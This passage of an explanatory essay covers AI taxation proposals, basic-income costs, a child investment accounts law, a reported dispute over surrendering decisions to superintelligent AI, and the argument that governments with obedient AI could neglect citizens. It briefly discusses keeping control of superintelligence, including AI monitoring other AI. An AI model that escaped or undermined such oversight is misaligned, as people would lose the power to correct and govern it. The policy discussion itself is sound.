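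National Law Review reports that Democratic leaders on the tax committees also want to tax AI and data centres more heavily. One option is to end "bonus depreciation", which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. Ending it would remove a tax advantage for buying machines, but it would not replace taxes on wages, because companies could still deduct the cost later.

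In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* listed taxes on computing power, or on the tokens that models produce, among ideas worth studying. Such a tax would be fairly easy to collect from a few large data centres. But it would make medical research and other useful work more expensive, and companies could avoid some of it by moving their chips abroad.

A basic income would cost far more than any of these proposals is likely to raise soon. Paying about 270 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or around 60% of current federal revenue. The United States has no national basic income, and forecasters on Metaculus think it is unlikely to have one even five years after AGI.

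A 2025 US tax law puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The law has little to do with AI, but it is the closest thing already enacted to a public stake in company profits. The children generally can't withdraw the money until the year they turn 18, which is 2043 for the oldest.

### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

People could receive a generous income and still lose control of how society is run. On 25 November, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that rival executives were pushing back against "a common view inside Anthropic". That view, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this would put people on "a slippery slope to forfeiting free will".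 Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that governs society is quite different from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

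Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but much less clear for many government decisions. An AI that recommends prison sentences or plans a budget is completing a task and also helping to govern. Officials could keep the legal power to overrule the AI but almost never use it, because they couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. Competition would make this more likely, since a ministry or company that checked every decision would fall behind one that didn't.

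thezvi argues that AI companies have no workable plan for keeping control of superintelligence, and that the only good way to avoid handing over power is not to build it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks people should stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping trustworthy systems ahead of dangerous ones. thezvi replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

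### Whether a state would serve people it doesn't need

Power could also become concentrated if AI obeyed its owners perfectly. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil, which has allowed some governments to grow rich while neglecting their people. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials.
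2. Citizens can therefore put pressure on a government by refusing to do these things.
3. With strong AGI and enough robots, machines could do the work, and a few owners of AI could supply most of the tax revenue.
4. A government could then neglect most of its citizens at little cost to itself.

One reply is that democracies already spend a great deal on people who don't work. Pensioners receive large benefits partly because they vote. Norway earns much of its income from oil but remains a democracy and saves the money in a public fund. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself harms democracy, since many of the worst-governed oil states were badly governed before anyone found oil.

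These examples show that a government can serve people whose labour it doesn't need, but they come from countries that still need plenty of workers, police and soldiers. A leader who ignored an election today would need thousands of people to carry out orders, and some would refuse, whereas a leader with obedient AI and robots might need only a handful of people.

Developers could preserve some of this protection by building AI that refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government might treat such limits as a security risk if a private company sets them. Congress could instead require the limits by law, as it could require AI companies to slow down. The White House accord covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but it includes no promise by companies that their models would refuse unlawful orders.
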